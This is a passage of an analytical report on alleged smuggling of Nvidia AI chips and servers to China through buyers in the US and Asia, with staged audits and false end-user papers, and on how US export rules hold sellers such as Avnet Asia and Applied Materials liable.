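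The judge withdrew his demand for White House records on the day the trial should have started. Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports that he found prosecutors had met their disclosure duties without those records, and that the same order delayed the trial. His chambers had already said there was no new trial date.

The policy change does not make the earlier paperwork accurate. Nobody in the alleged conspiracy had applied for a licence in 2025, and the January 2026 policy still requires one. However, a jury may find it odd to convict people for shipping a chip that the government has since agreed to license.

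### Janford Realtor and its supplier

In November 2025 the Justice Department charged four people in Florida, Alabama and California with conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering. The buyer was Janford Realtor, a Tampa company run by Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li. Prosecutors say it had never completed a property deal despite its name, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

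Dennis reports that the group allegedly exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand, and that agents stopped a further shipment of 50 H200s. Janford received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, which roughly matches the value of the goods. BIS's valuation of the pallet in the Yuan case works out to $7,800 per A100, so 400 would cost $3.1 million. As with Hao Global, the bank records showed a link to China that the company's name and contracts did not. John Eisenberg, head of the Justice Department's national security division, said the defendants had falsified paperwork and created "fake contracts".

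The word "Realtor" would have been on the purchase order, so a supplier could have noticed something odd without an ownership database. BIS's general red flags include orders that do not fit the buyer's line of business, and a property company ordering data-center GPUs is an obvious example. Denied-party screening would not detect that mismatch.

The indictment alleges that the defendant from Alabama, who ran an electronics company there, supplied GPUs to the other defendants for illegal export to China. Prosecutors say he knew where the chips were going. If he did, even a sale to a Florida company was an offence.

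If the allegation is true, better questions on the end-user form would not have helped, because the person asking them already knew the real answers. Investigators could still use his invoices to see what he sold and when, but they could not use his file as independent evidence of who the end user was. They would have to get that from others who handled the goods or the money, such as the freight forwarder, the bank or the supplier's own supplier. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes still described the case as a set of allegations.

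### Two exporters in the Los Angeles area

In the two California cases, the company accused of smuggling was also the exporter, so the export papers were its own account of the sale.

The U.S. Department of Justice charged Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, who ran ALX Solutions in El Monte, with breaking the Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the EAR. According to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling*, prosecutors say the illegal exports ran from October 2022, when BIS introduced the chip controls, to July 2025. Authorities arrested both men in August 2025.

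Al Jazeera's *US charges Chinese nationals with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports that export records showed at least 21 shipments from ALX to companies in Singapore and Malaysia. One of them, in December 2024, contained H100s, was falsely labelled and lacked the required licence. According to the affidavit, the recipients were shipping and freight-forwarding companies that did not appear to have paid ALX. Its payments came from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024.

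The customs database was fairly useful here because it preserved a list of shipments that investigators could count, with consignees they could look up. A freight forwarder as the final recipient is one of BIS's general red flags, and an official can see it from the filing alone. But the stated destinations were hard to believe because of who had paid, which the filings could not show. The affidavit also cites messages on the defendants' phones about sending controlled chips to China through Malaysia, which are better evidence of intent than anything in the shipping papers.

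The newest of the four cases concerns Earthmade Computer and its owner, Greg Lui. Prosecutors allege that Earthmade helped smuggle into China more than $300 million worth of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Dennis says the servers went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China, and that $176 million moved through wire payments. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) also mentions Singapore and false paperwork.

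Lui has been arrested but not convicted, though some coverage has treated him as if he had been. Uko and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* both describe accusations that prosecutors have yet to prove. The $300 million figure is also an allegation. If it is right, Earthmade alone accounts for nearly twice the value of everything Hao Global ordered.

EconoTimes describes a Los Angeles case in which the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore and the papers looked valid when the goods left. The description could fit either company. Prosecutors said the goods needed no licence for either destination at the time, so an exporter who wrote "Malaysia" instead of "China" could avoid a licence application that BIS was almost certain to refuse.

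### How much the sellers' files helped

The four cases differ mainly in who lied to whom. The table gives the prosecutors' version, which only Hsu and Hao Global have admitted.

| Case | Who deceived whom | False entry in the papers | More accurate record | Stage of the case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hao Global | The buyer deceived Lenovo | End users in the United States and Thailand | Bank transfers and the courier's records | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
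| Gong and Yuan | The network deceived customs and tried to deceive BIS | "Adapters" for Canada; other goods for Germany and Taiwan | The forwarder's bill of lading and the group's own inventory | Not-guilty pleas; trial postponed, June 2026 |
| Janford Realtor | Buyer and supplier together deceived the authorities | A property company as buyer, with fake contracts | Wire transfers from China | Charges, November 2025 |
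| ALX Solutions | The exporter deceived customs | Recipients in Singapore and Malaysia | Payments from Hong Kong and China | Charges, August 2025 |
| Earthmade Computer | The exporter deceived customs | Buyers in Malaysia or Singapore | Wire payments, possibly | Arrest, around 1 October 2026 |

EconoTimes reports that five recent prosecutions, including the Super Micro case, have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one decision to exclude key evidence, but it does not name the case with the excluded evidence or give the reason for the decision. The dispute before Judge Hoyt was about a separate question, what prosecutors had to hand over to the defence.

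Lenovo's file is the only one in these cases that clearly came from an outside seller whom the buyer had deceived. It probably contained enough to justify more questions, but it became useful only after BIS had begun to suspect the customer. Hsu's statements about the end users then became part of the case against him. The pickup of 14 March let agents connect Hao Global's purchases to a logistics company, and they later saw the relabelling in its New Jersey warehouse. If Hsu's papers had got the January order past Atlanta, Lenovo would have had a signed assurance about a company in Thailand and perhaps no reason to look at it again.

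The companies that sold to ALX and Earthmade may have similar files. Those would show how many GPUs each exporter bought and what it said about its customers. Investigators could compare the number bought with the quantities the exporter declared to customs. The exporter's end-user statements are much less valuable, because a dishonest exporter can write both the questions and the customer's answers.

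Bank records showed where the buyers were better than any trade document did. In the Hao Global, Janford and ALX cases, money arrived from China or Hong Kong while the trade documents named an end user somewhere else. A smuggler can invent an end user, but a real buyer still has to pay for the chips. The seller rarely sees these payments, because its customer collects them first and then pays from an American account. A distributor could ask a new reseller to show who was funding a large order, although an honest reseller might not want to reveal its customers to a company that could sell to them directly.

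The November 2026 chip rule now requires a licence for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which appear repeatedly in these cases as false destinations or as stops on the way to China. It does not extend this requirement to Canada, Germany or Taiwan, the destinations listed in the warehouse network's papers. It also does not stop shipments of H200 baseboards that are declared to customs as adapters.

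## Cases that ran through buyers in Asia

A smuggler who declares Malaysia as the destination of a shipment bound for China risks being caught at every airport on the way. Delivering the servers to the declared destination and moving them afterwards is safer. Prosecutors in New York, Singapore and Taiwan allege versions of this method in three cases, and the seller's delivery records in those cases may be entirely accurate. In a fourth case, involving two companies in Thailand, the orders failed before anything shipped.

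### Super Micro and "Company-1"

The largest of these cases by far concerns Super Micro, a California server builder. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a company co-founder, director and senior vice president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

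The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged route. Liaw and Chang told executives of a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers that were really for customers in China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth in 2024 and 2025. Super Micro assembled many of them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

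Super Micro would not release the servers internally without evidence of who would use them, so Company-1's executives and the defendants allegedly prepared false documents that named Company-1 as the end user. If so, a founder of Super Micro was helping a customer deceive Super Micro's compliance staff. Reporting suspicious facts to senior people, as BIS advises, does not help if one of them is part of the scheme.

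The compliance staff noticed how fast Company-1's purchases were growing. They put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors say Chang also arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying. Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says these individuals deceived the company too.

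Those leases had to account for thousands of servers. Even at $500,000 each, probably a high price for the models involved, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 servers. At about 13 kilowatts each with cooling, they would need about 65 megawatts. A lease is easy to forge, but a site that size needs a grid connection, and the local power company would know whether it had one.

### The count of 2,107 servers

In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone to China and the inspectors were looking at "dummy" servers, non-working replicas that the defendants had set out in a warehouse Company-1 rented.

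KION reports that Sun sent one of the auditors photos and videos of the staged servers while the auditor was away from the warehouse, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for. A newspaper account quoted in Law in Action's *For the Love of Motherland* describes messages about a staging crew of 100, some of whom would drive forklifts, and about catering and a 20-seat shuttle bus.

The audit record was therefore good evidence that somebody had seen many objects that looked like Super Micro servers, in person or in pictures, but poor evidence of where the GPUs were. At the price assumed above, even a genuine count of 2,107 would have covered less than half of what Company-1 had bought, though the audit may have concerned only some of the orders. An auditor who found all the servers in a warehouse months after delivery also had good reason to ask why they were not in use, because a company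 that rents out computing power earns nothing from stored servers.

Switching on a single server would have exposed the replicas, because none of them worked. A more careful smuggler might mix real machines with the fakes, and the auditor would then need to test a random sample. If one server in ten is fake, a sample of 30 has about a 4 per cent chance (0.9³⁰) of missing every fake. The auditor would also have to choose the sample on the spot and bring someone who can run the machines. A buyer might also borrow working servers for the day, but reading the GPUs' serial numbers through software and comparing them with the factory's list would catch this.

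### Stickers and a hair dryer

The Commerce Department conducted its own inspection in December 2025, and some of the same dummies were allegedly used again. On 18 December, the day before the visit, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing them. The U.S. Department of Justice says the two men used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, then repacked the dummies in Super Micro's packaging. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors also allege that Sun answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

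The labels in this case made worthless goods look like the ones in the seller's records, whereas the new labels in the New York warehouse case hid what the goods were. An inspector who compared the stickers with Super Micro's packing list could have found a perfect match, which is a serious problem for any check that relies on the number on the case. The public allegations do not make clear whether the replicas fooled the officials.

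The defendants evidently knew that the inspectors were coming. Surprise visits are harder to arrange abroad because American officials normally need the host government's agreement, and the buyer is more likely to hear of a visit when more people know about it. Advance notice matters less if the inspectors choose which machines to test.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) had reported a court filing that showed the plea a month earlier. The agreement requires Sun to provide information and testify if prosecutors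 ask. He is under home detention in New York, and the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

Sun has pleaded guilty, but the allegations against Liaw and Chang are unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, and Chang remains a fugitive.

### Megaspeed and an order through Japan

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the March version and adds a third current defendant, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese executive who is also a fugitive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao used his companies to hide that his server orders were for Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, and for customers in China. Prosecutors say he also financed the purchases and coordinated the onward shipments. One of his companies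 develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

With the new charges, American law enforcement appears to have officially linked Megaspeed to alleged chip smuggling for the first time (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). Megaspeed is not a defendant. It has said it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal inquiry.

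Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) has the most useful detail on compliance. The outlet produced it with AI tools from the Justice Department's release and other news reports. Super Micro put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed was not a customer because it couldn't pass the compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf through a Japanese company, and texted that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

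If that is right, Super Micro's compliance staff made the correct decision about four months before Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list. But a hold applies to a named customer, so a different company could place the next order. Japan was convenient because most buyers there need no licence even under the November 2026 chip rule. Super Micro's file on the Japanese company could have been in good order, with the important fact in a text message on a senior vice president's phone.

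The messages continued after Nvidia's decision in June. Inquisitr reports that in July 2025 Liaw told Shao that Super Micro was starting to take orders for Nvidia servers and asked, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?" These accounts of the defendants' texts are allegations, and Liaw's lawyers may dispute what the texts mean.

Jensen Huang told lawmakers in December that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips. He also said that Nvidia blacklisted the company because it would not open some boxes, according to the headline of an earlier Fortune report that Oreskovic links to. A supplier learns more from such a refusal than from a count of closed boxes, though the refusal does not prove that the boxes are empty.

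### Two Thai companies that never got their servers

The sellers' questions worked better in the Thai case. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to smuggle GPUs to China through Thailand. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes the first order, from October 2023. English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million from a California hardware company, with a Thai company as the supposed end user. Of those servers, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China.

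In early February 2024 the maker of those chips, another California company, reviewed the order and tried to verify the Thai end user but could not, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and the sale was never completed. That April, English tried to buy another 500 servers on behalf of a second Thai company and signed a certification that that company was the end user, but this order also failed.

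The chip maker had no contract with the Thai company and was at least one step further from it than the server seller was. It still tried to check the buyer's story and found that nobody could confirm it. That finding matters because a supplier can stop a sale without proving where the chips would really go. The review came about four months after the order, a delay that might have annoyed an honest Thai buyer.

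The group's chat messages, now in the court record, are much better evidence of intent than the certification. Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch for new partners that mentioned buyers in China, and Zheng replied within half an hour, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." Zheng later wrote that since they were only talking, "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Elsewhere in the messages, English allegedly admitted faking the kind of company documents that sellers ask for.

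Police arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, and the other two men surrendered three days later. When Gerut wrote in May, the case rested on a complaint, not an indictment, and the government had until June to decide on formal charges. No servers left for Thailand, so this is a case of attempted diversion.

### Fraud charges in Singapore

Singapore does not enforce American export controls, but lying to a supplier can be fraud under its own law. In February 2025 it charged three men over false statements about who would use servers from Dell and Super Micro. Prosecutors valued the transactions at $390 million.

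K. Shanmugam, Singapore's minister for home affairs and law, said in March 2025 that the investigation began with an anonymous tip. The servers had gone to companies in Singapore and then to Malaysia, and he said the authorities did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. A court adjourned the case in May 2025 without a verdict.

The end-user declaration is more useful to prosecutors in this case than it would be in many American ones, because American law applies less clearly to a false form that stays in the seller's files. In Singapore, deceiving the private company that received the form can be the offence, so prosecutors may be able to win without showing that any GPU reached China.

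### 130 servers in Taiwan

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026 in a case involving 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs. Of those servers, 74 allegedly reached China. The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server company. The defendants include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan office and the chief executive of Albatron, a Super Micro distributor.

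On paper, the checks were much stricter than anything in the EAR. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) says buyers had to be on an Nvidia whitelist, document the end user and end use, and promise not to resell. For any order of more than eight servers, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro had to inspect the site in person. The headline counts only the eight people accused over the exports themselves; a ninth man is accused of writing false invoices.

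Flying Tiger said the servers would go into a data center run by Chief Telecom. That site did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 of them, and the defendants allegedly knew it. A B300 server draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so the order would have needed about 1.8 megawatts before cooling. The Nvidia manager allegedly told his company that the required verification had been done and asked it to approve the order. Super Micro then agreed to the sale.

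A project manager at Chief Telecom is also a defendant. A distributor that calls the data center, as BIS's guidance would encourage, relies on the honesty of whoever answers. Asking for a utility bill or sending an engineer from outside both companies would be safer.

The 130 servers were to move in three transactions, of two, 64 and 64. Prosecutors say the first two servers went to a Chinese buyer whom Albatron's chief executive had found after the original customer could not pay. The next 64 went to another Chinese buyer. From the last batch, eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong, and the authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. Of the 74 servers that got through, 50 went by way of Indonesia, 16 directly to China and the eight through Japan, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

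The head of Flying Tiger, who is still wanted, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the resales, about $286,000 per server. Prosecutors also accuse Albatron's chief executive of using false invoices to divert some NT$39 million from the company. A distributor's records are supposed to be a fairly independent account of what its customers did, but here the distributor's own chief executive allegedly introduced the Chinese buyer and falsified the accounts.

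The main charges are breach of trust and forgery. The Korea Times (2026) reports that prosecutors sought sentences of up to five years for seven of the defendants. In accounts published by early December, the case was still at the indictment stage. Nvidia has said it will work with the Taiwanese authorities, and Super Micro says its cooperation led to the arrests of its two former employees.

### Where each record failed

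The Super Micro and Keelung cases tested almost every record that a seller is likely to have. The table follows the prosecutors' allegations.

| Record | What it could establish | How the defendants got round it | What would have tested it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order | Who asked for the servers, how many and when | A company ordered for somebody else | The source of the buyer's money |
| End-user statement | What the buyer claimed | False leases; a data center without enough power | Confirmation from the power company or an outside engineer |
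| Delivery record | That the servers reached the buyer | They did not need to: the delivery was real | A second check after delivery |
| Company's own audit | How many apparent servers were in the warehouse | Replicas and an absent auditor | Switching on a random sample |
| Government inspection | Which labels were there that day | Labels moved to the replicas | Reading serial numbers from the running GPUs |

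The order and the payment were the hardest parts to fake because Super Micro required actual payment, so they are good evidence of how much each buyer bought. The end-user statement depended on people on both sides of the sale who profited from it. The two inspections were potentially the best evidence because they were the only checks made after the servers arrived, but their reliability depended on the tests the inspectors carried out.

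The delivery record has a different weakness. Even an accurate one shows only where the goods were when they were delivered. Suppose a driver delivers 64 servers to a warehouse in Southeast Asia and gets a signature. The servers could be flown to Shenzhen within a week, and the receipt would still be correct.

Servers can be moved quickly between delivery and an audit. In the spring of 2025, $510 million worth allegedly went to China within about three weeks, which would be more than 1,000 machines even at $500,000 each. Super Micro's audit came three months later. An audit the day after delivery would have found real servers, but it would have been just as misleading about where they were in June.

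More frequent visits would shorten the time between them but not eliminate it. They would also make the fraud more expensive, because the smugglers would have to keep a warehouse of replicas ready or bring the crew and the shuttle bus back each time.

### What gave the schemes away

A Taiwanese drug investigation led to the Keelung case, according to the television news site SETN's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億*. Prosecutors detained the first three suspects in May 2026 (Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*), and searches of the companies then led them to the insiders. By late July, when a court ordered the detention of the Nvidia manager, seven people were in custody (TechNews' *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026)). Super Micro's account of its own cooperation is compatible with this, because a company can still help substantially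 after police contact it.

The Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. The Thai orders failed because a supplier could not verify the end user, but prosecutors needed the chat messages to show what the three men had intended. In the Super Micro case, the strongest public evidence is the camera footage and the texts, and Sun can now explain both to a jury. It is not known what first made investigators suspect Company-1. Super Micro's compliance team found Company-1's growing orders strange enough to place holds, but the Justice Department has not said that those holds started the case.

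Taiwan is also the only one of the three places where authorities are known to have stopped much of the hardware after the buyer took delivery. Investigators can open the 56 servers, read the GPUs' serial numbers and match them to the makers' lists. For the other 74, they have the shipping papers and the defendants' statements.

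## When the seller is held responsible

In the American cases described so far, prosecutors have charged buyers, exporters, brokers and, in the Super Micro case, people who worked for the seller, but not Lenovo, Super Micro or Nvidia themselves. A seller's liability for a diverted GPU depends mainly on who made the forbidden shipment and what the seller knew at the time. BIS has answered those questions for sellers of other electronics, including one large distributor.

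### What BIS has to prove

Part 764 of the EAR lists the possible violations. They differ in how much BIS has to show about the seller's state of mind.

| Charge | What it covers | What the seller must have known | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| § 764.2(a) | Doing something the EAR forbid, such as exporting without a required licence | Nothing | Applied Materials |
| § 764.2(b) | Causing or aiding someone else's violation | Nothing is specified, though Exyte knew who the end user was | Exyte |
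| § 764.2(e) | Selling or handling goods despite a past or coming violation | That the violation had happened or was about to, or reason to know it | Avnet Asia |
| § 764.2(i) | Failing to keep required records | Nothing | M&M Wireless, with 90 such charges |
| Criminal prosecution | Wilful violations | That the conduct was unlawful | Hsu and Hao Global |

The first four are civil charges, which BIS brings itself and nearly always settles. The Justice Department brings criminal cases and must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the violation was wilful. The defendant must have known that the conduct was illegal, but need not have known which regulation applied. A conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

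### The size of the fines

The maximum civil penalty is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Baker McKenzie's *Annual Increase in Civil Monetary Penalties for OFAC, State, Commerce, and DOE*. It normally rises with inflation each January, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 increase, according to the firm's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*. A company that illegally exports one $2,000 gaming card could owe $374,474. For eight H200 servers sold for $2.4 million, the limit would be $4.8 million.

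The table compares some recent penalties, including any amounts that BIS suspended, with the value of the goods. The figures come from BIS's orders and announcements and from its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. For Coastal, the brush maker mentioned earlier, they come from Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* (2026).

| Company and year | Who got the goods | Value of goods | Civil penalty | Penalty as a multiple of value |
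| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | SMIC | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2 |
| Bosch, 2026 | Huawei | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 |
| Integra Technologies, 2024 | Eight users in Russia | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | 0.5 |
| Exyte, 2026 | SMIC's Beijing unit | $2.9 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |
| Avnet Asia, 2021 | Buyers in Iran and China | $1.2 million | $3.2 million | 2.6 |
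| Coastal PVA Technology, 2026 | Two SMIC units | $400,088 | $1.7 million | 4.2 |
| Haas Automation, 2025 | Listed parties in Russia and China | $29,254 | $1.5 million | 51 |

Small sales can lead to large penalties because the maximum penalty applies to each violation. BIS charged Haas with 42 violations over machine parts worth less than a new car.

Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, paid the statutory maximum penalty. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, the company sent partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finished them there and shipped them to SMIC without a licence. BIS had told the company by letter that such shipments needed one. The penalty is the second largest BIS has ever imposed, but it equals only about four days of the company's fiscal 2022 revenue. The Justice Department and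 the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their inquiries without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026).

For a distributor, a denial order could be much worse than a fine, because a wholesaler of American chips would have little left to sell. The order bars a company from taking part in any transaction in goods exported from the United States under the EAR, and forbids everyone else to supply it with those goods. BIS often imposes such an order but suspends it on condition that the company pays its fine and commits no further violations. Applied Materials has a suspended three-year order, and must also audit its China business for 2026 and 2027 and send BIS the results.

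Companies that report their own violations usually pay less. Bosch disclosed its sales to Huawei and paid half their value, according to BIS's *News and Updates*. Exyte also disclosed its violations, and its penalty was about a quarter of the $5,700,060 maximum. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty on German Company* (2026) says that disclosure probably helped Exyte avoid a denial order, but that BIS still chose to charge it.

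This credit matters less to a distributor whose customer secretly resold GPUs to China, because a distributor that did not know about the resale may have no violation of its own to report.

### When somebody else makes the shipment

The first seller is usually no longer exposed to liability once an independent buyer resells the goods, because a reseller that ships them to China is the exporter. To hold the first seller liable, BIS would have to show that the seller knew the goods would go to China or helped to send them there.

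The protection is weaker if the seller already knows who will get the goods. Exyte is a German company that plans and manages the building of chip factories. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, its Chinese subsidiary arranged for suppliers in China to deliver 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and similar parts to SMIC's Beijing unit, which is on the Entity List. Exyte never shipped the parts, which were already in China and were in the least restricted category of goods under the EAR.

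Exyte's subsidiary knew that SMIC was the end user but did not realise that American law required a licence when one Chinese company delivered such goods to another. BIS charged 13 counts of causing a violation, and Exyte admitted the conduct. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke stresses how remote the distributors were from Exyte. By the same reasoning, a server maker that misunderstood the licence rules and helped a Chinese customer buy through a Malaysian distributor could still be liable for the distributor's shipment.

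Integra Technologies sold transistors and related parts to eight Russian users through two outside distributors. BIS brought 94 charges, none of which required proof that Integra knew of a violation. BIS treated Integra as the exporter and the distributors as part of the route.

The EAR's definition of an export creates another risk for sellers, because goods that only pass through a country count as exported to their destination. If a Malaysian "buyer" was just a stop on the way to Shenzhen, BIS could argue that the American seller exported to China without a licence, which is a violation whatever the seller believed. It is unclear how far BIS would press this against a seller that had asked sensible questions and got convincing lies. But BIS did not allege knowledge when it charged Avnet Asia over goods that reached China through Hong Kong.

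### Avnet Asia

Avnet Asia is the Singapore arm of Avnet, a large global distributor of electronic components. BIS's *Order Relating to Avnet Asia*, dated 29 January 2021, lists 53 violations between October 2007 and January 2015, involving goods worth about $1.2 million. Many of the goods were components that needed a licence for export to China or Iran. In most of the sales, the distributor's own staff helped hide the end user.

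One account manager worked with an Iranian trading company. False documents named a Singapore company as the customer for 19 orders that were for Iran. For nine more orders, the manager told end users to order through a second Singapore company and prepared documents describing it as the end user, though it was a trading company. Two junior employees knowingly took part.

A second account manager secretly owned part of a Hong Kong customer. He wrote forms naming it as the end user of controlled parts, then used it to ship at least some of them to China. An American company repeatedly asked Avnet Asia for assurances about this customer, but the employees who received the questions relied on the account manager's word and checked nothing else.

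List screening failed too. In 2009 Avnet Asia's software flagged a sale to Wing Shing, a Hong Kong company that had been on the Entity List for more than a year. Staff ran the check again, as they normally did, and the software found no match. They confirmed that Wing Shing was on the list, but a manager told them to go by the second result. Five sales went through, worth $2,094 in total. A screening log that kept only the last search would have shown no match for Wing Shing.

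The Hong Kong scheme ended after BIS officials conducted an end-use check there in June 2015 and the Commerce Department told Avnet Asia what it had learned. BIS completed 1,786 such checks in fiscal 2025 on shipped goods of all kinds subject to the EAR.

BIS imposed a $3,229,000 civil penalty on Avnet Asia, with $1,508,000 suspended, and a two-year denial order, also suspended. Avnet Asia paid prosecutors another $1,508,000 to settle its criminal liability, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Takes Action against Avnet Asia* (2021), so its payments to BIS and prosecutors totaled $3,229,000. The company admitted responsibility for its former employees' crimes in return for a non-prosecution agreement. Prosecutors indicted one of those employees, Cheng Bo, apparently the second account manager.

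That account manager had no management duties and hid his stake from his colleagues, but BIS still charged the company with knowledge or reason to know. A distributor therefore can't count on escaping liability by showing that a dishonest salesman deceived it.

### Nine days for Arrow

The government can also act against a distributor without accusing it of any violation. On 8 October 2025, BIS added two companies with the Arrow name, Arrow China Electronics Trading and Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong), to the Entity List. Arrow, one of the three large distributors named at the start, had sales of $28 billion in 2024.

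Since 2017, countries in the Gulf and the wider Middle East had recovered the wreckage of armed drones flown by the Houthis and other Iran-backed groups, and the debris contained American components. BIS said in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) that the two companies and eight others had "facilitated the purchase" of some of these components. It did not say that the sales were illegal, and a listing does not require that. The committee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a company's activities threaten American security or foreign policy. Suppliers immediately needed a licence to send the two companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS would presumably refuse it.

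Arrow said that it had complied with the law. BIS sent it a letter lifting the restrictions on 17 October, as Freifeld reported for Reuters the next day. The formal removal took effect on 10 November. BIS's *Revisions to the Entity List* (2025) attributes the removal to new information about how the companies were related and to promises of better export compliance.

The new information seems to have been partly about names. BIS had listed six aliases under Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong). Arrow now says the aliases belong to it but the Hong Kong company does not, although Arrow's spokesman had called that company a subsidiary when BIS listed it. BIS removed the aliases but left the company on the list. A distributor that screens for "Arrow Electronics" can therefore still match a listed company that apparently has nothing to do with Arrow.

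BIS may have granted relief quickly because the case against Arrow's units was weak, or because it did not want to cut off a major distributor for long. The published notices do not establish which, but they do show that a listing can affect a distributor far sooner than a fine. Avnet Asia, for example, settled more than five years after the end-use check that exposed its employee.

### American components in Russian weapons

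Distributors have faced similar questions about Russia on a much larger scale. Gerut reports that Ukraine's corruption-prevention agency counted 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons and traced 72 per cent of them to the United States. A chip in a missile proves that the maker's product reached Russia, but it seldom shows which distributor sold it. It also seldom shows whether the sale was illegal at the time, because BIS greatly tightened its controls on Russia only after the invasion of February 2022.

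*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, published in September 2024 by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined chip makers' compliance. Its main criticism about distribution was that the companies had no clear view of where their products went. It recommended that they audit the export compliance of all their distributors every year, according to Kharon's *Senate Calls Out Semiconductor Industry for Weak Export Control Compliance*. It also recommended smaller, more frequent audits of particular parts of the chip makers' own compliance programmes whenever problems arose or the rules changed.

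The EAR do not generally make a chip maker audit its distributors, so the subcommittee was asking for more than the law requires. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, explained why at a hearing, where he said manufacturers were "objectively and consciously failing" to stop Russia from benefiting from their technology, according to Defense One's *The big loophole allowing Russia to access US chips?* (2024). The accusation that they failed "consciously" is serious because the rules depend on what a seller knows, but it is not a legal finding.

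A group of Ukrainians has sued Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics in Texas over injuries from Russian airstrikes, arguing that the companies failed in their duty to keep components from people who should not have them. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that they had not made the sales themselves, and the court was due to hear arguments on that in May 2026. Mouser denies the allegations. If the suit succeeds, independent resale would protect a chip seller less in Texas courts than it does under the EAR.

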